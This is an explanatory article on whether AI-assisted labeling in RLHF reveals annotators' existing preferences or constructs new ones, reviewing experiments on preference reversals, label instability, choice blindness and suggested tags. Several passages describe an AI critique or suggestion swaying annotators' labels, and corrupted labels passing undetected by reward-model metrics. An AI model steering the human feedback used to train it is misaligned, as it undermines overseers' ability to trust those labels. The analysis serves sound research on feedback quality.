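# How to test whether AI assistance reveals or constructs the preferences in human feedback

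## What does it mean to reveal or to construct a preference?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their outputs. Developers use it to give language models qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as tact or a sensible tone. An annotator is a person who makes these judgments, and a label is one recorded judgment, such as "answer A is better" or a harm rating of 70 out of 100.

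In assisted labeling, an AI shows the annotator a suggestion, a critique, an argument or an already filled-in answer before the final label. Sometimes the annotator's choice then changes. The help may have brought out a preference the annotator already had or created a new one, and the recorded label looks the same either way.

### From a label to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the basic method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference labels and use them to train a reward model, which scores any answer with a single number for how much people would like it. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model, but they still train on human preference data, as *Three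 Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out.

The annotation guidelines in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) are a fair example of what annotators do. The annotator reads a query, skims the document that the AI could draw on, and sees two responses side by side. The annotator highlights passages they like or dislike, gives reasons, and picks A or B, with ties allowed only in exceptional cases. Other interfaces ask for a graded comparison (Anthropic's early one used an eight-point scale with no midpoint), but Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* that almost everyone ends up reducing the answer to one chosen and one rejected response.

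The usual formula for turning these pairs into scores is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Here *r(A)* is the reward model's score for answer A, and the left side is the probability that a person prefers A to B. Suppose the scores are 1 for A and 0 for B. The predicted chance of an "A" label is then about 73%. If the annotator chooses A, training widens the gap between the scores a little. If the annotator chooses B, training narrows the gap, and the update is nearly three times as strong because the model gave that label a lower probability. Changing one label therefore reverses the direction of the update, and the formula doesn't account for why the annotator changed it.

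### Forms of help

The simplest form of AI assistance is a suggested label. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested three versions with annotators who tagged quotations: a list of suggested tags, the same list with a note that it came from an AI, and a colored highlight on the suggested tags in the interface. A pre-filled label goes further because the assistant enters the answer and the annotator only corrects it. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators with more negative attitudes toward AI corrected pre-filled labels more often, including some that were right, so their corrections partly reflected those attitudes.

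A critique supplies reasons by pointing out strengths and faults in the answers, with or without a verdict. The raters in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), for instance, saw various combinations of a model's judgment, its evidence and reasoning, and its confidence. Related help is already used to produce training data. In the pipeline of *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), annotators use generated "preference attributes" to verify preference pairs. An argument for one side is an unbalanced critique, in which the assistant makes the best case it can for A and none for B.

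An annotator learns almost nothing from a bare suggestion except which label the assistant favors. A critique or an argument combines facts with a point of view, so its effects are much harder to interpret.

### One changed label, four explanations

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot whether a twelve-year-old should have a smartphone. Answer A advises waiting until fourteen and cites a national medical guideline. Answer B gives considerations on both sides and leaves the decision to the parent. An annotator reads both and leans toward A. An AI assistant then offers a critique stating that the guideline does not exist and that A lectures the parent, while B respects the family's judgment. After reading the critique, the annotator chooses B.

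Perhaps the annotator always cared about leaving parents free to decide but had not noticed how hard A pushes them. This is revelation, in which the assistance helps the annotator express a preference they already had. A slower reading would have led to B anyway, because the critique only drew attention to something already in the text. Afterward, the annotator would choose B again without the assistant and would judge similar pairs by the same standard.

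The annotator may instead have changed their choice because the critique said the guideline does not exist. That would be learning, because the annotator wanted well-supported advice before the critique and still does, and only their belief about A has changed. Any credible source of the same fact would have had the same effect, whatever its wording, and the new choice should last as long as the belief does. But if the assistant was wrong and the guideline is real, the same process produces a worse label.

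The annotator may also comply without changing their view. They still think A is the better answer but pick B because the assistant seems authoritative, or because disagreeing takes effort and they have forty more pairs to label. They treat the assistant's critique mainly as a hint about which answer they are expected to pick. Their earlier preference is intact, so they choose A again when they work without the assistant.

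In construction, the most awkward of the four cases, the annotator cares about both firm advice and respect for a family's judgment but begins with no settled way to weigh them, and the early lean toward A was weak. The word "lectures" makes one consideration vivid, and the annotator forms a sincere preference around it. If the assistant had reported the same missing guideline but then called A "candid" and B "evasive", the annotator would have chosen A and felt just as sure. The preference therefore depends on how the assistant presented the facts as well as on the facts themselves. It might fade afterward, or the annotator might remember the choice and stick to it, so persistence alone would not prove that the preference existed beforehand.

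Asking the annotator can't show whether AI assistance revealed or constructed a preference, because an honest person could say "I prefer B" in either case. The two explanations differ on what the annotator would have chosen with different help, which nobody can observe for a single annotator and a single label. Both are also likely to occur together, since the same annotator can learn about the guideline and be influenced by the word "lectures".

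Even stable values may not determine a single label. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, set out to change how people express preferences without changing what they value. In one illustration, a vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for each coin and gains fifty for reaching a goal. Two people who share these values can disagree about which of two short stretches of driving is better if one adds up the points and the other asks which stretch shows better decisions. The researchers tried displaying the relevant quantities, training people in one way of judging, and rewording the question, and each intervention had a significant effect in at least one setting. A critique could likewise change the rule an annotator uses to get from values to a label.

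### Preferences built at the moment of asking

The idea that a question can create a preference draws heavily on experiments on gambling. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes a study that Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. One bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets are worth 9 chips on average.

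Participants chose the two bets about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% put a higher price on the long shot, and so did 87% of the people who had just chosen the safer bet. Psychologists call this a preference reversal. Slovic's explanation is that when people set a price, they start from the amount they could win and adjust downward too little, but when they choose, they pay more attention to the odds.

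Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman found that 90% of these reversals came from the method of asking and only 10% from circular preferences. Reversals don't seem to be limited to gambles. When people chose between two road-safety programs, 67% took the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When other groups filled in a missing figure to make the two programs equally attractive, only 4% of their answers implied that same choice.

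The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate preference reversals with experiments designed around thirteen possible objections, including the suspicion that participants behave oddly around psychologists. The reversals persisted. Later researchers eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. An annotator who judges a new pair of answers each time gets little of this.

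In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse reported a more extreme case. When the same Americans were asked the same policy questions about two years apart, only about 65% took the same side both times on a typical question, compared with the 50% that coin flips would give. Converse concluded that many respondents had no opinion and answered anyway, and he later called such answers "non-attitudes". But *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* reexamines the same panel and rejects the claim that only 20 to 30% of the public held true attitudes, partly because people with real attitudes can still give answers that vary over time. Likewise, an annotator in the smartphone example who wavers between A and B may have a weak preference or none.

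### The case that preferences were there all along

By contrast, standard choice theory in economics assumes that people have a stable ranking of options, know what it is and act on it, as *Preference Discovery* explains. In the theory of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938, a shopper who buys one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another has shown a preference for the first.

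Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, defend a strong version of the view that tastes are stable. They compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. When behavior changes, they look for a change in prices, incomes or skills. On their account, a person listens to more and more good music because practice has made each hour of listening more rewarding, not because their taste has changed. An economist of this school would try to explain the annotator's switch to B by what the critique taught or the effort it saved, and would never conclude that the critique constructed the preference. Stigler and Becker concede that their thesis can't be proved directly and ask readers to judge it by its usefulness. It is a productive research strategy, but it cannot settle whether a particular critique created a particular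 preference.

Plott later took a middle position, the discovered preference hypothesis, in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes*. Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, summarizes it as the claim that people have coherent preferences, which unfamiliar tasks can hide and which experience and incentives bring out. A defender of assisted labeling would want to make a similar claim about a good assistant. The evidence for the hypothesis is mixed at best. When Sugden and several colleagues tested it, violations of standard choice theory often persisted even after participants had repeated, paid experience of the tasks.

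In correspondence that Sugden published, Kahneman rejected Plott's hypothesis but kept a role for "true" preferences. Some people say they would not replace a lost theater ticket. If they then consider losing the same sum in cash, they often decide that they would buy a ticket. People who consider the cash version first rarely change their answer when they turn to the lost ticket. Kahneman took this informal observation to mean that people can sometimes tell which of their conflicting answers is really theirs. In other cases, such as a choice described first in lives saved and then in lives lost, they are dumbfounded. This suggests a stricter standard for saying that the annotator's preference for B was revealed, which is that the annotator would still stand by B after seeing both the "lectures" critique and the "candid" one.

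Many researchers partly accept both views. *The Synthesis of Preference* agrees that people often construct preferences, but says that carefully engineered laboratory tasks may overstate how often they do. That seems right for labeling too. Few annotators need to construct a preference to choose a correct answer over a garbled one, though more may need to for the smartphone question.

### A taxonomy for feedback labels

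Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply the psychological tradition to RLHF in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They argue that RLHF assumes each annotator has a preference, the task captures it, and pooling many labels recovers the truth when annotators disagree. Critics have focused on the third assumption, but Ghafouri and colleagues question the first two and sort labels into four categories. The examples below come from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI responses. In each, one annotator scored identical content more than once on a 100-point scale.

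| Category | What lies behind the label | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the annotator answers because the task demands it | A routine greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment built on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" scored 87 and 54 | Improve the way of asking; interpret with caution |
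| Measurement artifact | A failure of the task or of attention | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not a firm one | An AI's agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | Train on it, and respect disagreement |

Non-attitudes and constructed preferences overlap, and Ghafouri and colleagues separate them by content. A greeting doesn't give people much to have a preference about, but the neutral reply about Kanye does, because a reader can see it as balanced or evasive. The score depends on which interpretation comes to mind. Answer B in the smartphone example can be interpreted in the same two ways.

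Constructed preferences can still be useful. An annotator who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and training on it can be reasonable. The problem arises when the choice varies with something a model should not learn, such as surface wording. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) gives another reason not to dismiss the labels. In PRISM, it finds stable differences in how much weight people give to features of a response, even though the estimates for any one person reproduce poorly.

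The taxonomy concerns labeling in general, and Ghafouri and colleagues' experiments do not include an assistant, so it fits the four explanations only loosely. Revelation requires a genuine preference, and construction corresponds to a constructed one. Compliance can occur when a person has a genuine preference or only a non-attitude. The taxonomy has no category for learning, because it sorts labels by the state of the preference and does not account for new facts.

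An assistant also weakens the main test for genuine preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues check whether an annotator gives the same answer when asked the same question again. But an assistant that offers the same critique every time can make an annotator's labels consistent even if the annotator has no genuine preference.

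## How much do labels change when there is no assistance?

An annotator who picks A on Monday may pick B on Thursday, even without reading an assistant's critique in between. This happens often enough that a count of changed labels means little by itself. Any test of assistance therefore needs a baseline, the rate at which labels change without help.

### What random mistakes would produce

Suppose an annotator has a stable preference for A but reports it wrongly with probability *e*, through a slip or a hasty reading. The annotator labels the same pair twice, and a mistake on one occasion makes a mistake on the other no more likely. The two labels disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

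$$P(\text{disagree}) = e(1-e) + (1-e)e = 2e(1-e)$$

If *e* is 0.10, the labels disagree 18% of the time, so someone who reports a fixed preference correctly nine times out of ten will seem to change their mind almost one time in five. An error rate of 20% gives 32% disagreement, and choosing labels by coin flip gives 50%, the maximum.

The illusion gets worse if researchers look only at people who first disagreed with the assistant. Suppose 1,000 annotators judge one pair, 800 of them prefer B and 200 prefer A, and all have a 10% error rate. On the first pass, 260 choose A, of whom 180 prefer it and 80 chose it by mistake. If those 260 judge the pair again without help, on average 72 of the 80 switch to B, and 18 of the 180 choose B by mistake. That makes 90 people, or 35%, who switch. If an assistant had recommended B between the two passes, a researcher could easily have concluded that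 it persuaded about a third of the people who disagreed.

An assistant that helps people express what they already think can also reduce the rate of changed labels below the no-assistant baseline. Suppose it cuts the error rate on the second label from 10% to 2% and has no other effect. Disagreement between the two labels then falls from 18% to about 12%, because people make fewer new errors the second time.

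However, the formula can't distinguish occasional mistakes from a lack of preference. Disagreement of 18% would also arise if 64% of annotators never made a mistake and the other 36% had no preference and flipped coins. A third label doesn't help, since 73% of people would give the same answer all three times in either case. Ten labels per person would distinguish the two cases, because people with a 10% error rate nearly always choose the same side at least seven times, while most coin-flippers split more evenly.

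### Asking the same people again

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) is one of the few studies to collect ten labels per person. Participants decided which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of the paper's two studies, six scenarios appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the patients' sides and the order of the facts so that people would be less likely to notice the repetition.

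The 52 participants in the analysis gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time on three easy scenarios and 86 to 88% of the time on three contested ones. On the contested scenarios, two answers drawn at random from the same person would differ roughly a fifth of the time, because either answer could be the unusual one. Individuals ranged from always giving the same answer on these scenarios to splitting their answers evenly.

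*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar study of 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Participants changed their answers to repeated questions about 6 to 20% of the time on average, depending on the scenario, and more often when the facts favored different answers. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session. The longer the gap between two sessions, the less the two models agreed, although the relationship was weak.

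Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients over the sessions. This could be due to fatigue, or their views could have been settling with practice. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that the data can't distinguish the two. Either way, the formula's assumption of a fixed preference plus random slips is too simple for some people, and part of the change that follows an assistant's critique may come from practice at judging.

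*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used a task closer to choosing between chatbot answers than kidney allocation is. Participants compared two answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one of which drew on stored personal information. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They favored the same answer as before 68% of the time. Agreement was 74% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better".

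Under the formula, 32% disagreement corresponds to an error rate of 20%. That is probably too high, because the scale allowed ties, and a move from "slightly better" to "about the same" counted as disagreement. With only 75 comparisons, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 57 to 79%, even if the comparisons were independent, which they weren't. Still, if about a third of preferences between AI answers change within three days, a study that finds 30% of labels changed after an AI critique may have found only changes that would have happened without it.

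### Inconsistent scores in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same problem in PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets that other researchers had collected. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people talk with language models and score the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to score the same 150 prompts for harm from 0 to 100.

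Neither design deliberately repeats prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched for similar ones. They used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how closely the lists matched on a scale where 1 means identical. They kept pairs that the same annotator had scored and whose similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the shifts they saw within annotators.

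By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. Neither figure is a baseline, although both will often look like one.

In PRISM, the search matched prompts but not replies, so a pair could count as inconsistent because the annotator liked one reply better. This may explain the 70 of the 136 inconsistent pairs that had the same prompt but different replies. Such pairs are common in PRISM because people scored replies from up to four models to their opening prompt. When Ghafouri and colleagues paired the ratings more broadly as a robustness check, about 55% of roughly 44,000 pairs were inconsistent. Much of that probably reflects ordinary differences in quality between replies.

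All 673 observations in PluriHarms come from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judge that four of those pairs differ in meaning. In one pair, the first prompt asks how a school records and shares grades, and the second asks what personal details the school keeps on pupils. Their average harm scores were 28 and 51, respectively. An annotator who gave those scores would count as inconsistent for noticing a real difference. Such differences are to be expected, because Li and colleagues built the dataset by having a language model write eleven versions of each starting prompt, from harmless to plainly harmful, and keeping up to two of them.

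The three remaining pairs ask for the same thing in different words, yet 29% of their paired scores still differed by more than 15 points. This is a better estimate of instability, although it combines the effect of rewording with the change that would have occurred even with identical wording.

The cleanest data are 44 cases from PRISM in which the prompt, the reply and the model were all identical. The scores differed by 35 points on average and by as much as 90. Using the taxonomy described earlier, Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

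The set included only cases that were already inconsistent, so this result does not show that 57% of labels are non-attitudes. Calculating a rate of change would also require knowing how many identical items received similar scores, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that they cannot estimate rates for consistent annotators from their sample.

The sorting also depends on their judgment of each case's content, including the type of exchange, the quality of the reply and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it. They found that all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, were non-attitudes. But they chose that label because they thought nobody has real preferences about greetings, so the finding is close to circular. They concede that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

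After the opening turn, PRISM participants scored two replies from the same model at once. The model might well have answered a simple "thank you" with the same words twice, so some of the identical replies could have been side by side on one screen. Others may come from different conversations, where the same polite reply could be apt in one and annoying in the other. The whole task took 70 minutes on average, so few of the repeats are much evidence of whether scores are stable over days.

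### Defending a choice one didn't make

People can also fail to notice that a choice they made seconds earlier has been swapped, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. To test for it, an experimenter secretly swaps what someone chose, asks for their reasons, and sees whether they object. In the original experiment, people chose between photographs of faces and caught only 13% of the swaps as they happened.

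Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the trick to feedback on AI answers. Fifty annotators each judged 20 pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset. After some of the choices, annotators saw the selected reply alone on a new page and had to justify their decision. On four of the 20 trials, the page showed the other reply instead, under a heading that identified it as their choice. The page omitted the labels A and B, and annotators could not go back to compare.

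Annotators objected in 18 of 200 such trials (9%). One annotator had chosen a reply that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. When the page displayed the other reply, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, the annotator praised it as specific and accurate.

That example is atypical. Wu had language models trace the content of each justification, then checked their work by hand. Only 21% drew on the swapped reply, while 35% fitted the reply the annotator had originally chosen and 36% were too vague to trace ("Good response. I like it"). Annotators who wrote from memory of their original choice may not have read the new page closely, or may have noticed the mismatch and ignored it, but neither would mean they had adopted the other preference.

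Eleven of the 50 annotators objected to at least one swap, and nine more described the manipulation only in a closing questionnaire. In total, 40% showed some awareness of it, far more than you would expect from a detection rate of 9%.

The gap exists partly because a trial counted as detected only if the annotator wrote in the justification that the displayed reply was the wrong one. An annotator who suspects a swap may keep quiet because it could be a glitch or their own misclick, or because a complaint might hold up their pay. Failing to object is therefore weaker evidence of construction than failing to notice. The distinction matters a great deal for telling construction from compliance, because an annotator who notices the swap and says nothing has kept their own preference, as in compliance. Wu, who also trained reward models on deliberately reversed labels, argues that it makes no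 difference to a developer, because an unreported swap corrupts the data either way.

Wu never asked annotators to choose between the same two replies again, so the experiment doesn't measure how often their choices change. The 91% of swaps that went undetected therefore doesn't mean that 91% of preferences are unstable. Many of the pairs may also have been close calls, since the annotators agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. The experiment does show that a fluent justification is poor evidence of a prior preference. Researchers who ask annotators to explain why they accepted an assistant's suggestion should expect plausible reasons whether or not the assistant changed anything.

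### Could it all be carelessness?

A skeptic could explain most of this without a theory of preferences. Labeling is dull, people click quickly, and PRISM's slider hid its number, which made it easy to give a different rating each time. On this view, clearer instructions and stricter screening would fix the problem.

Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks and perform consistently on unambiguous items, and that it varies with the content and wording. This reply is more convincing for some of their cases than for others. The annotator whose scores for one greeting ranged from 10 to 100 may have stopped paying attention, since attention is most likely to lapse during dull exchanges.

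The kidney studies provide stronger evidence, and the changed answers in them look much more like hard decisions than lapses of attention. Boerstler and colleagues discarded every session in which a participant failed an attention check, and the people who wavered on contested scenarios were almost perfectly stable on easy ones in the same sessions. That stability doesn't rule out carelessness, because people can answer easy questions consistently without paying much attention. But careless answers should be faster, and the unusual answers were slower. On one contested scenario, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they stuck to it. Distraction might explain some of the slow answers, but answers also varied most when a person's other choices implied that the two patients were nearly tied, which would make the decision hard.

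Carelessness surely accounts for some of the change in any real labeling project. Researchers can estimate how much by including items that any attentive person would get right. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were. They saw some pairs again after a delay, with the order reversed, and they also rated catch items in which the two responses were identical. If someone passes the catch items but changes their answers on the repeated pairs, inattention is a less likely explanation.

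### What the baseline has to match

The baseline must use the same items as the test of assistance. Instability was near 1% on easy kidney scenarios and around 13% on contested ones, so a baseline from easy pairs would make almost any assistant look influential on hard ones. The baseline should also use the same question format. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 annotators scored replies one at a time and, on another occasion, chose between the same replies in pairs. The preference implied by an annotator's scores matched their direct choice only 60% of the time. Most mismatches involved a tie in one format, but 12% of cases were reversals.

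The baseline must also have the same interval between labels as the assisted condition. In the kidney study, a window right after each choice showed which patient was about to receive the kidney and let the participant go back. Participants went back in fewer than 2% of trials, even on the contested scenarios where their answers differed much more across sessions. An experiment in which the critique appears moments after the first label therefore needs a baseline taken moments later, with the same invitation to reconsider and no critique. A three-day retest would overstate how much change to expect in that experiment, while an immediate baseline would understate it if the second label came three days later.

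Finally, baseline annotators should have no assistance either of the two times they label a pair, and it is safest to choose people who have not used the assistant at all during the study. If annotators saw a critique before the first label, their two labels could agree because both followed the critique. Help with other pairs could also increase agreement by teaching annotators the assistant's standards.

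Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between the two showings. In their example, five annotators label 2,000 items each, and repeating 5% adds 500 labels and only $250 to a $5,000 budget. If the label changes on 18% of those repeats, the margin of error is about three percentage points. For a single annotator with 20 repeats, it is about 17 points. A project can therefore measure its overall baseline fairly well with too few repeats per person to tell which annotators are unstable.

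## What does a comparison with unassisted annotators show?

Researchers can also test assistance without asking anyone the same question twice. They randomly assign annotators from one pool to work with or without the assistant, and have both groups label the same items. Random assignment means the groups should differ only by chance in their tastes, care and rate of slips. If their labels differ by more than chance would explain, the assistance caused the difference.

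For a choice between answers A and B, the effect is a simple subtraction:

$$\text{effect} = P(B \mid \text{assisted}) - P(B \mid \text{unassisted})$$

Suppose 1,000 annotators judge the two smartphone answers. Half work alone, and 40% of them choose B. The other half read the critique, and 60% of them choose B. The critique raises the share choosing B by 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about six points.

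This is an average, so it shows little about individuals. The critique may have moved 20% of people from A to B and had no effect on the rest. It could also, in principle, have changed everyone's answer, if the 60% who would have chosen A chose B and the 40% who would have chosen B chose A. In both cases, 60% of the assisted group picks B.

The difference between assisted and unassisted labels also doesn't show which of the four explanations is correct. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer B and every annotator mistakenly chooses the option they don't prefer 10% of the time, so that 74% of unassisted labels favor B. If a critique cut the error rate to 2% and did nothing else, that share would rise to about 79%, and the rise would be revelation. If the error rate stayed at 10% but about one in five of the people about to choose A gave in to the assistant, the share would rise by the same amount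 through compliance. Annotators could also produce the same five-point rise by learning a fact or forming a new preference on the spot.

Even the average effect is only trustworthy if assisted and unassisted annotators work at the same time. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, unassisted raters who checked facts in AI answers improved from 75% accuracy in the first round to 83% in a later one, apparently through practice. The researchers would have credited the assistant with some of that gain if they had compared later assisted raters with the first unassisted ones, so they ran new unassisted baselines alongside the assisted conditions. Dropout can also distort the comparison, for example if bored annotators quit more often when they have no help.

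### Suggested tags for 200 quotes

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Hope Schroeder, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara compared assisted and unassisted annotators. The study had 410 annotators (350 according to the abstract of the published version) and over 7,000 annotations. They read excerpts from recorded community conversations and ticked every tag that applied. The main dataset had 200 quotes from New Yorkers discussing COVID-19 and vaccines, and 20 tags such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". A second had 200 quotes from conversations in Boston and 41 tags. Five people labeled each quote in each condition, and each person took part in only one condition.

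The control group saw no suggestions. The other groups saw GPT-4's suggestions as a plain list, as a list credited to AI, or as highlights. The researchers then repeated the plain-list condition with suggestions from a second model, Llama 3.1 70B, and repeated the control and plain-list conditions on the Boston quotes.

To measure the effect, they worked out what share of the model's tags the annotators had also applied. The usual rule in such projects is to accept a tag if at least three of five people chose it, but the researchers tried stricter rules too. These are the results for New York:

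| Annotators who had to apply the tag | Overlap with GPT-4, no help | Overlap with GPT-4, with its suggestions | Overlap with Llama, with its suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% | 65% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% | 53% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% | 30% |

The jump from 40% to more than 80% probably overstates the effect on individuals, because a majority vote magnifies it. Suppose each annotator has a 45% chance of applying one of GPT-4's tags without help and a 70% chance when shown the suggestion. The chance that at least three of five annotators apply it then rises from 41% to 84%. This is a rough model, since real quotes vary in difficulty, but the result could have occurred even if a typical annotator accepted fewer than four out of five suggestions.

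The researchers also treated the crowd's tags as the right answers and calculated GPT-4's F1 score, which penalizes both wrong and missed tags and equals 1 for a perfect match. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the majority tags of unassisted annotators and 0.79 against those of annotators who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score likewise rose from 0.44 to 0.79. GPT-4's score rose much more for "Health Education & Support" (from 0.20 to 0.76) than for "Unmet community needs" (from 0.45 to 0.55). If annotators had just copied the suggestions, every score would have been close to 1.

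These changes could alter the findings of a study that relied on the labels. Without assistance, 4 of the 200 quotes received the tag "Basing decisions on data" from a majority of annotators, which made it the rarest of three personal motives for health decisions. When annotators had seen the plain list, 19 quotes received the tag from a majority, which tied it with "Getting back to normal".

Annotators gave the list similar ratings for helpfulness and accuracy whether it was headed "Suggested tags from AI" or "Suggested tags", and overlap stayed within the range in the table. If they were deferring to AI in particular, you would expect the heading to matter. But this is weak evidence against compliance, because annotators who saw the plain heading may have guessed that the tags came from AI, or deferred to the researchers who provided them. Other experiments vary the named source more directly.

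Assisted annotators also reported understanding the New York task better and being more confident in their answers than the control group, with small to medium differences. Their performance on check questions did not change significantly, but the researchers had picked those questions because nearly everyone agreed on them in a pilot, so the questions could detect only a serious misunderstanding of the task.

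The suggestions also didn't save time. People spent 66 to 79 seconds on each New York quote with GPT-4's help and 54 seconds without it. The longer times don't rule out rubber-stamping, because the assisted groups had an extra question to answer about the quality of the suggestions. That question is a flaw in the comparison, since it gave annotators a reason to think about the suggestions that would be absent in ordinary labeling.

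### The same pattern among experts

Crowdworkers may be unusually easy to influence. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) had already run a similar test with four policy experts, who assigned topics to paragraphs in transcripts of interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labeled one transcript alone and a different one with GPT-4's suggestions. Their agreement with GPT-4, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), averaged 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them.

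GPT-4's precision against the experts' labels (the share of its topics that the experts also chose) rose from 44% to 71%, and its recall (the share of the experts' topics that it found) rose from 58% to 80%. The experts got through 225 words a minute with help and 96 without, excluding one expert whose work was interrupted.

These averages hide large differences between experts. One expert's kappa went from 0.29 to 0.84 and another's from 0.60 to 0.62. The second expert sped up the most, from 87 to 330 words a minute, so experts who work faster don't necessarily follow the model more. Choi and colleagues report a very small p-value for the overall difference in agreement, but they treated each paragraph as a separate observation when only four people made the decisions.

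Choi and colleagues conclude that the suggestions "anchored" the experts, pulling their judgments toward the first answer they saw. The suggestions probably changed the labels, but anchoring is only one possible reason. Experts who thought aloud while using the suggestions came to find that many matched their own thinking. People would say this if the assistant had revealed their views, but the choice-blindness experiment suggests that they might say it even if it had not.

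### Why a shared suggestion makes everything look better

Agreement between annotators, their confidence and the model's measured accuracy are the usual signs of good labels, but all three can rise even if none of the annotators has a preference to reveal.

If annotators have no opinion about a tag and each flips a coin, any two of them agree half the time, and a majority of five matches the model's suggestion half the time. Suppose they all see the same suggestion, and each follows it 60% of the time and flips a coin otherwise. Each label matches the suggestion with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Two annotators now agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and the majority of five matches the suggestion 94% of the time. Agreement is higher and the model looks nearly perfect, even though every label still comes from a coin flip or from the model.

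The rise in GPT-4's F1 score has the same weakness. Its tags for the New York quotes were identical in both calculations, so the score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 only because the answer key became more like those tags. Schroeder and colleagues warn against scoring a model this way and point out that giving several annotators the same suggestions also raises agreement. An annotator can treat a suggestion as a second opinion whether it is right or wrong, and can feel just as confident in a constructed preference, as in the smartphone example.

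Shared suggestions also weaken majority voting among annotators, the main protection against bad labels. *Bias in the Loop* cites earlier work in which errors from pre-filled labels were more systematic than the errors people made alone. Five people's independent mistakes tend to cancel out, but if all five accept the same wrong suggestion, the majority is wrong too. Training a reward model on the labels may not expose the problem either. Wu found that reward models learned from corrupted labels without any visible change in standard performance measures.

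Agreement doesn't always rise with AI assistance. In *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), annotators who looked for hate speech in posts combining text and images had a kappa of 0.59 when they saw a model's hints. When the same annotators labeled 500 new posts without hints, it was 0.57. This result doesn't fully support the paper's conclusion that the hints had a negligible influence, because the annotators may have picked up the model's standards while they had the hints, and two sets of labels can show equal agreement while favoring different answers. A better test would compare the labels people gave to the same posts with and without hints.

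### Help with comparing and rating answers

Assigning tags or topics differs from the usual task in RLHF, where annotators choose between two answers. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool for that task. The tool splits each answer into single claims, fades the claims that a model scores as less relevant, and links similar claims across the two answers. It doesn't recommend either answer. In the main study, 160 people compared five pairs with the tool and five without it.

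Participants' choices matched the original human labels in a public Anthropic dataset 66.3% of the time with the tool and 61.6% without it. Among participants who were not fully certain, the gain was 6.4 percentage points. The original labelers had not used the tool, so copying a shared suggestion can't explain the improvement. The improvement is therefore better evidence that the tool reveals preferences than a rise in agreement with the assistant would be.

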